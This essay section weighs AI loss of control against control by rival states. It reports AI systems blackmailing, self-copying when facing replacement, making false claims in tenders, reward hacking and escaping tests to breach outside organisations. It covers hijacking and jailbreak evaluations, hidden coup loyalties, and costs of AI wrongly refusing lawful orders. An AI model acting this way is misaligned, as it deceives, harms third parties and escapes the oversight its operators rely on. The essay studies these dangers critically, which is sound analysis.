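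Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations the following summer on at least 14 models from six developers, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It described the results as a snapshot of what researchers find when they actively look for serious misalignment under controlled conditions. It also cited a case outside the laboratory, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library, to pressure him into accepting a contribution he had rejected. In newer models, a low rate of blackmail could mean that a model has better aims or that it has recognised the test, a difficulty that was not emphasised in the 2025 results.

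Chinese researchers have found similar behaviour in their own experiments. The Straits Times describes one in which agents competed for contracts in a simulated tender. Each agent had information about what its product could do and what the customer required. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. When the researchers let the agents learn from earlier rounds, deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models produced similar results.

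In another experiment, at Fudan University in Shanghai, a system running on an Alibaba model found information that it would be replaced. It then copied itself to another computing environment without being told to. The Fudan experiments covered Chinese, American and French models.

A Chinese model trained on the outputs of American ones could have picked up some of their faults, so these similarities are not quite independent evidence from two countries. But it makes little difference to a government choosing between two models whether they share a fault because one learned it from the other or because their developers used similar methods.

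### What American evaluators measured

The US government's main comparisons measure something else. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation covered performance and cost, and it also tested three things that are easy to run together:

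- Agent hijacking happens when an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. A test of this measures whether outsiders can take an agent away from its principal.
- Jailbreaking happens when a user words a forbidden request so that the model stops refusing it. This mainly concerns misuse.
- Political narrative is what a model says about subjects such as Taiwan. CAISI counts how often the answers match inaccurate or misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party.

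Hijacking would be very serious for the defence ministry because a hostile state could hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice that makes the planning system send spare parts to the wrong port. The system would then serve the enemy, whatever it said about the constitution. The table shows what CAISI reported on hijacking and the other two questions for DeepSeek and later Chinese models.

| Model and date of test | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Political narrative |
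|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, September 2025 | The most secure one was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions | The most secure one complied with 94% when jailbroken, against 8% for US models | Four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
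| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No publicly available attack succeeded | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 tasks in developing attacks on software | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Not reported | Safeguards did not stop it attempting offensive cyber tasks | Not reported |

Scores for political narrative depend heavily on language. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but very little in Spanish or Arabic, though it tested Kimi on a larger set of questions, so the two models' figures are not comparable. A model's allegiance should not change with the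 language of the question, so these scores more likely reflect which answers the developer had to get past Chinese regulators.

The results on hijacking and jailbreaking are a stronger reason to avoid the DeepSeek models of 2025 than to avoid Chinese AI in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on that model. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not for as long as closed American ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek are both Chinese companies, and the two evaluations were less than a year apart. A ministry that judged both companies by their nationality would have missed the improvement.

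GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards than American models in other respects, and it answered more sensitive questions about biology. Part of that gap may come from how companies release their models. CAISI tested the closed American models as the public gets them, including any filters the developers add. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and anyone who does the same can remove the model's refusals altogether. An American company that published its model's weights would face the same problem.

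None of these evaluations tested whether a model would deceive its own operators or resist correction. The planning system could therefore have scored very well on them, because it resists hijacking, refuses to help criminals and repeats no Chinese propaganda, even though 200 trucks are missing from the list.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their cybersecurity skills and into Hugging Face's systems. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. According to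 Colville, OpenAI also identified reward hacking as a primary driver. This was the same trick as in the truck example, but on a much larger scale and involving other people's computers.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI wrote in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI was supposed to be in control of these agents, but for about a week it couldn't correct their behaviour because it didn't know what they had done. It then moved to contain them.

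At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. By August, Meta had also reported a model going rogue. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

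None of these agents worked for a hostile state. They belonged to American companies, and their victims included another American company and the government of a close American ally. Because several of the agents were taking hacking tests, it is partly fair to blame poor containment rather than the agents' aims, especially for Anthropic's models, whose evaluations were misconfigured. But keeping an AI under control includes containing it properly, and defence ministries also make configuration mistakes.

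In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that people who worry about AI falling into the wrong hands miss a danger that democratic and authoritarian states share. Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, points out that law works by holding persons responsible and threatening them with sanctions. An autonomous AI is not a legal person, and threatening it with sanctions doesn't change what it does. He concludes that its conduct is neither legal nor illegal, and that no state can hold it to account. The incidents support him insofar as America's courts and free press didn't prevent them. But his conclusion goes too far, because a court can still punish the company that ran the AI, much as it can fine the owner of a dog.

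### Why fewer Chinese incidents are known

Reuters examined more than 200 documents about agents running on Chinese models and found at least 20 studies or evaluations that described deception, self-copying or attempts to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown. Someone who trusted Chinese AI could take the lack of such evidence as a sign that its developers keep better control of it.

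But their own accounts make that hard to believe. The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said that it connected to an outside machine without instructions and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency, until security systems stopped it. Colville reports that DeepSeek's agents tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems during training. In September, Alibaba published a comparison of its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the test environment to find answers. (Alibaba competes with Z.ai, but it admitted that its own model tried as well.)

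Chinese agents may be less able to escape. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk American companies were debating. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the difference is one of degree.

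If this explanation is right, and Chinese developers stay about eight months behind American ones and take no more care, something like the Hugging Face attack could happen to one of them in the spring of 2027. Officials at China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was only three to six months behind. If they are right, such an attack could happen sooner.

Chinese companies may also have had incidents that outsiders never heard about. Colville explains that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose some incidents. Z.ai took down its public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified and announced that future findings would go through state databases. In the United States,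 the victim was the first to disclose the Hugging Face attack, but a Chinese victim might report such an attack only to the government.

A victim outside China could complain without Beijing's permission, so the lack of such complaints is some evidence that Chinese AI agents haven't broken into many foreign systems. The evidence isn't strong, because a victim may not know whose agent attacked it. Hugging Face, for example, announced that it had been attacked four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably involved.

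Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results published by launch. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, though leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models.

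Direct evidence also points to weak safeguards in Chinese models. The China Media Project got instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max by using a simple, years-old jailbreak that OpenAI had long since blocked. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk and only four as lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. There is therefore a reasonable case for preferring American AI because Chinese developers have been slower to protect their models against misuse.

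That case could weaken quickly, as the hijacking results for GLM-5.2 show. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun found large improvements in DeepSeek's version 4.1, which approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Global Times is a state newspaper and Fangcun has a business interest in AI safety, so the claim needs independent checking. But Fangcun also reported that the model sometimes prioritized finishing its task over the restrictions on it, which can happen even in a model that is good at refusing criminals.

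The tests found reward hacking, deception and sensitivity to being tested in models from both countries. They can't show which country's AI is more likely to escape control. Determining that would require running the same tests on models of similar capability, counting how many agents each country runs and for how long, and collecting incident reports that don't depend on each company's willingness to publish them.

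The ministry would still have good reasons to buy its planning system from a domestic supplier. A domestic court can order the supplier to hand over its records, and a rival government can't easily order the supplier to plant a hidden instruction. But even with a domestic supplier, someone would have to go to the depots and count the trucks.

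## When AI obeys its government and the order is the problem

Suppose inspectors count the trucks at the depots and find the planning system's list accurate. The system does what the defence ministry wants, and its operators can stop or correct it whenever they like. Then the president loses an election and orders the system to move two brigades into the capital overnight and to withhold fuel from every unit whose commander might object. The system complies, and by morning the brigades are outside parliament, fully fuelled.

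The system is under control and has not malfunctioned. It is intent-aligned if the president's intentions are the ones that count. All the harm comes from the order, and tests for reward hacking or hidden aims would not have revealed it.

### People who can refuse

A president who tried this with human staff would need thousands of people, some of whom might refuse. In August 1991, a KGB special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI would remove this limit on dictators.

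The argument also applies to elected governments, because they too rely on people to carry out orders. A court ruling against a democratic leader only has an effect if officials and soldiers act on it. If machines that obey him have replaced those people, he can ignore the ruling.

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. Many people took part willingly in the worst crimes of the twentieth century, and officials have resisted just orders, such as those to desegregate schools. But a leader planning a coup can't be sure who will refuse, and anyone he asks might warn somebody. He could ask an AI in private, and if it refused, he could order engineers to retrain it and ask again.

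### How a few people could take over

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

An AI workforce could become loyal to a leader instead of an office without anyone planning a coup. For example, a head of state might point out, correctly, that he commands the armed forces, while a rival's threat of war has the army in a hurry. The developers then train the army's robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. This makes no difference until the two conflict. By then, the robots could make a coup possible without having replaced the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from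 intervening.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, most likely to the head of the company that makes it. Suppose he replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation does the same to the next, and eventually one of them runs the army's drones. Army inspectors would then be looking for something planted generations earlier, in a system that is trying to pass inspection. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. When Forethought published the report, secretly building a loyalty into a prominent model would have taken a lot of work by people who might notice or talk. Automating those people's jobs removes another chance for somebody to refuse.

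Finally, a few people might have much better AI than everyone else. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up AI research, the internal models could become far more capable than the public ones in that time. A chief executive or a president could demand access to the internal models without safeguards. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run one to ten billion copies of such an AI, each working five times as many hours as a person, assuming the AI uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

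Forethought proposes countering such a monopoly by sharing capabilities widely. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, warns that as similar hacking skills spread, a smaller group will be able to cause serious disruption at an opportune moment. Forethought allows for cases where public release is too dangerous, and would then still give access to auditors, legislators and many people inside the company and the government.

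The report describes scenarios without estimating their probabilities, and each scenario requires several things to go wrong. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That record is reassuring, but it comes from human soldiers, so it is weak evidence about how robots would behave.

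An AI-enabled coup could also end in a loss of control. If the AI only pretended to be loyal, it could help the plotters win and then seize power itself. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum version of the report, explained that this would be hard to prevent because the plotters have to trust the AI in order to seize power, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time.

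### Making a coup harder

Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders might need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Armies should buy AI from several independent developers. Outside auditors should be able to examine a model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code that trained it. Companies should also review logs of how people use their models, because someone could get help with a coup through requests that each look innocent.

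A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards might prevent most attempts. It also expects some safeguards to be hard to remove, including contract terms, which a government can't change on its own. The US government tested that claim less than a year after Forethought published it.

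### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms of use for defence work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions and couldn't see how the military used its model. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did not originally regard these restrictions as a security risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

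That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic held that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

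Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom someone might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

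Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and promised to move to "a better and more patriotic service".

Hegseth was now judging an American company by its allegiance. In a memo, his department warned that Claude was a black box under a hostile party's control and might contain backdoors. But in court, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government's only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that the department couldn't trust the company.

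On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns what an "adversary" might do to a military system, while the second law covers "any person".

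The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court's majority found this fear reasonable even if Anthropic meant no harm. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic had helped to fix. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the California court found had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

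On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the California injunction blocks one designation, and the other is in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

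### Whether a company should be able to say no

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the people, and that a supplier that can withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. As an example, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. Having to call could cause a dangerous delay during a missile attack.

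Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also object to letting AI companies decide how much military risk is acceptable, though they criticize the rush to adopt military AI. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI. By Starr's standard, neither Anthropic nor a single cabinet secretary writing a memo should set them, and Congress would be a better choice.

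Anthropic can reply that its refusal on weapons was a judgement about its own product, just as a manufacturer can state a ladder's weight limit without claiming a veto over who climbs it. The refusal on surveillance is harder to defend this way. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but Anthropic also thought the law was out of date, and updating the law is Congress's job. Still, a company can decline to take part in surveillance without having authority over surveillance policy. Some uses may be wrong whoever asks for them, and a company that thinks so can refuse without stopping the government from looking elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

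One company's refusal gives it little veto power and the public little protection, because the government can turn to another developer. If every capable developer refused, the public would be protected, and the developers would have a real veto. Two of Forethought's safeguards also conflict here. Buying AI from several developers helps guard against hidden loyalties, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a developer that insists on limits.

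Some companies will refuse a government demand if they would lose only the contract, but far fewer will if they could also lose other customers. The California court said the department was free to choose its suppliers but not to impose sweeping penalties on one for criticizing it. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk as well.

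Trump had already used federal purchasing to influence AI in July 2025, when he signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Much like the Action Plan of the same month, it tells agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology. This partly resembles Forethought's advice that government AI should not serve partisan interests. But the officials who judge a model's neutrality work for a president with strong views about which ideologies count as bias. The order also mainly covers models' output, so a model could satisfy it and still plan the move on parliament. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", although the company's two limits would apply equally to a left-wing president.

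### When the government disagrees with itself

A rule that AI must obey the government doesn't say which part of the government. Suppose parliament has forbidden troops in the capital, a judge has ruled that the president's order is illegal, and the president's lawyers say the judge has no jurisdiction. The developers could give the planning system any of these rules:

| The system obeys | What happens | How the rule can fail |
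|---|---|---|
| The president | The brigades move | The president is the one staging the coup |
| The defence minister | The brigades wait for the minister's approval | The president can replace the minister that afternoon |
| Parliament's laws | The brigades stay where they are | The law may not cover the next order |
| The courts | The brigades stay where they are | Courts can be slow, disagree or side with the president |

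The third and fourth rules work here, but only because parliament and the judge acted in time. Human officials face the same problem, but some follow the president and others the judge, and the confusion can slow a coup down. If the army runs on thousands of copies of one AI, they could all take the same side at once. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack a system that most officers consult, and it tells them all that the coup already has broad support.

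The Anthropic dispute shows how inconsistent a real government can be. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about contract language, "I think we are very close here." By April, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos, according to news reports that the California court cites. An AI told to follow the US government's wishes about Anthropic would have had trouble working out what they were.

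### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law. In high-stakes settings such as government, they want developers to design agents that rigorously comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse orders to break them. Nobody would have to translate the laws into code, because AI can already read and reason about ordinary legal language. Designed this way, the planning system would refuse the president's order if it recognised the order as illegal.

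A law-following AI would have to judge for itself whether a use is lawful, at least in clear cases. Hegseth's "all lawful uses" clause also makes the law the limit, but the department's own officials would usually make that judgement, and the AI would do as they say.

Many cases aren't clear. After 25 September, a defence contractor might have asked its AI whether it could still use Claude. The answer depended on which law applied, what the contract said and whether an official had given written instructions to stop. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the answer varies from case to case for a contractor's administrative work. An AI would be nearly useless if it refused whenever the law was uncertain, and easy to exploit if it went ahead whenever somebody offered a plausible legal argument.

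A leader can also make an unlawful plan look lawful. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that other AI systems will accept. They could also divide the plan among copies of an AI, so that one drafts a declaration of emergency, another plans a training exercise near the capital, and a third updates the list of legislators' home addresses. Each task could be legal, and no copy would need information about the others' tasks.

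The most serious difficulty is that the law itself may permit the abuse. Governments often lack the staff to use their powers fully. With cheap AI, a government could inspect the taxes of every opposition donor and prosecute every small mistake, while leaving its own supporters alone. Each prosecution might be legally sound, even if selecting people this way was not. Similarly, the rules on watching people in public may date from a time when police could not follow everyone at once. A legislature can also pass a cruel law by a proper vote, and a law-following AI would enforce it more reliably than human officials, some of whom might have chosen not to.

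Even so, an AI that refuses plainly illegal orders would be better than one that refuses nothing. It would stop the cruder abuses and force a leader to change the law first, which takes time and is harder to do secretly. A country would still need a legislature that passes decent laws and courts that can strike down bad ones.

### What refusal costs

An AI that can refuse its government is harder to abuse but also harder to control. Suppose the planning system receives 10,000 orders a year, ten of which are unlawful. It refuses nine of these, but it also wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful orders, which is about 100 wrongful refusals a year, or eleven for every abuse it prevents. Most would be a nuisance, but in a war one of them might leave a unit without ammunition. The figures are invented, but any system that screens for something rare will have this problem unless it makes very few mistakes.

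Developers can reduce wrongful refusals by having the AI refuse only a short list of extreme acts, such as using troops against a legislature. They can also have the system pause a suspicious order and send it to a second office, perhaps a judge, who could let it proceed within minutes. A mistake would then usually delay the operation rather than prevent it. But the judge needs to understand the order, and the president must not be able to choose which judge gets it.

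Anyone who can have the planning system retrained can remove its refusal, unless an outsider must approve the change. Letting the system resist retraining would be worse, since it might be wrong about the constitution. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that an official may try to force a company to drop its limits. So the approval should not be left to the official whom the refusal restrains, or only to the company that installed it.

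The appeals court's decision makes this harder in the United States. If a model's possible refusals can justify excluding its maker, a developer who trains a model to refuse to help with coups could lose its defence business. A secretary of defense could exclude such a model for general unreliability without saying that he objected to this particular refusal, and he might be right that it was unreliable. Congress could protect developers by specifying which orders military AI must refuse and requiring every supplier to meet the same standard. Elected representatives would then set the limit, and an army could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

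*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, supports training AI with guardrails but argues that a model's good character is "never a substitute for our democratic process". The planning system's refusal might keep the brigades in their barracks for a night, but someone with the authority to remove the president would have to do so by morning.

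## Comparing the loss of control with control by a rival

A government that takes both dangers seriously has to decide how much of one to risk to avoid the other. If it races, it is more likely to build superintelligence before its rival does, but also more likely to build something it can't control. The right choice depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Nobody knows those numbers, but an example with made-up ones helps show which of them matter most.

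### A race with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two countries can build superintelligence, and the first to do so decides what happens next. One government scores the possible futures. A future in which it controls its own AI scores 1, and one in which nobody controls the AI scores 0, whoever built it. A future in which the rival controls the rival's AI scores v. The worse the government thinks a rival's victory would be, the lower v is.

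If the government holds back, it has a 50% chance of finishing first, and there is a 10% chance that the winner, whichever country that is, loses control. If it races, its chance of finishing first rises to 80%, but the chance that the winner loses control rises to 40%, because both countries hurry. The average scores are:

- Racing: 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2v)
- Holding back: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v)

The number before each bracket is the chance that the winner keeps control, and the expression inside the bracket is the average score if it does. If v is 0.5, for example, racing scores 0.54 and holding back scores 0.675. Racing scores higher only if v is below about 0.09, so to prefer racing, the government would have to think a rival's victory almost as bad as losing control.

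Someone who judges AI by its allegiance leaves out the chance of losing control. With that chance set to zero, racing scores 0.8 + 0.2v and holding back scores 0.5 + 0.5v, so racing is better whenever v is below 1. By this reasoning, the American government should race against any country whose victory it would like even slightly less than its own, including Canada.

The answer also depends on how much danger racing adds. The table varies only the chance that the winner loses control if the government races.

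| Chance of lost control if the government races | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| 10% (no more than if it holds back) | 1 |
| 20% | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 40% | 0.09 |
| 50% | Never, unless v is negative |

In the last row, racing is worse even if a rival's victory is as bad as losing control, because the government would finish first and keep control 40% of the time if it raced and 45% if it held back.

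People who favour racing can fairly object that the example assumes both countries are equally careful. Suppose the rival would lose control 60% of the time if it finished first, whether or not the government raced, while the government's own chances stay the same. Racing then scores 0.48 + 0.08v and holding back scores 0.45 + 0.2v. The threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.25, because the rival would usually lose control even if it won. If the rival would lose control 90% of the time, racing would be better for every v below 1.

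This is a respectable reason to race, and it treats the rival's identity as evidence of how likely its developers are to lose control. But that evidence could also favour the rival. If the government's own developers have a 60% chance of losing control and the rival's have only a 10% chance, the government should hope the rival finishes first whenever v is above about 0.44.

### Racing to the Precipice

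The example assumed a level of danger from racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out how much danger developers would choose if each responded rationally to the others.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum of μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

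Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, as long as the AI works, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The v in the earlier example is therefore 1 − e.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. Greater enmity makes the extra chance of winning worth more. The teams keep cutting until the gain from a further cut equals the expected loss, at a safety level of μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams. If that level is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

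The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and a μ of 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Value of a rival's success (v) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
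| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, even though nobody has become better at making AI safe. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities increases it, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to cut back on safety. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 at an enmity of 1, but 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5.

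Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With five teams at full enmity and no information, the chance rises from 50% to 80%. The danger falls if capability matters more than taking risks, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change that balance, which depends largely on the technology. They are more hopeful about enmity, which countries could reduce by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

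These percentages aren't forecasts, because real developers don't know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds and can change their minds during a race. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts all the teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. That assumption is reasonable for extinction but less so for an AI that escapes control and mainly damages the country that built it.

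At full enmity (an enmity of 1), a team gets 0 if its rival builds an AI, whether the rival keeps or loses control of it. This puts the substitution of allegiance for safety in mathematical form, because the safety of the rival's AI no longer makes any difference to the team. Katzke and Futerman's imaginary United States reasoned this way when it counted any Chinese superintelligence as a disaster, whether or not China controlled it.

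Even a team with full enmity has some reason to be careful, since a disaster with its own AI also scores 0. Someone who also assumes that their own side's AI can't fail no longer has that reason.

The table also shows that exaggerating how bad a rival's success would be can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose a rival's success would be worth 0.5 to each team, but both teams believe it would be worth nothing. If neither knows its own or the other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 50%, even though both teams reason perfectly from what they believe.

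### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that countries wouldn't slow down even if they all feared the same disaster. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead. The players race as if there were no danger, however large the catastrophe.

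Suppose the chance of lost control in the invented example is 40% whether or not the government races. Racing then scores 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2v), and holding back scores 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5v). The shared factor of 0.6 doesn't affect the choice, so the government should race for every v below 1. A government that ignored the danger completely would also race, but this one races because it believes it can't do anything about the danger.

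*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting the players affect the danger. In its model, two firms develop AI while safety improves at a fixed speed. If the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back are both stable, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all favour holding back. But if the danger grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety, a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI.

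So it matters a lot whether one country can reduce the danger by slowing down. A small developer probably can't do much, because others will continue. The United States probably can, since it has most of the leading developers and, if ChinaTalk is right, Chinese companies would also slow down without American models to learn from. An American official who says the danger is the same whatever America does needs to explain why.

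### Whether tyranny could become permanent

The value of v depends heavily on how long a rival's rule would last. Nazi rule in Germany was about as bad as government has ever been, but it lasted twelve years. Under lock-in, AI would make a political order so durable that nobody could reform or overthrow it.

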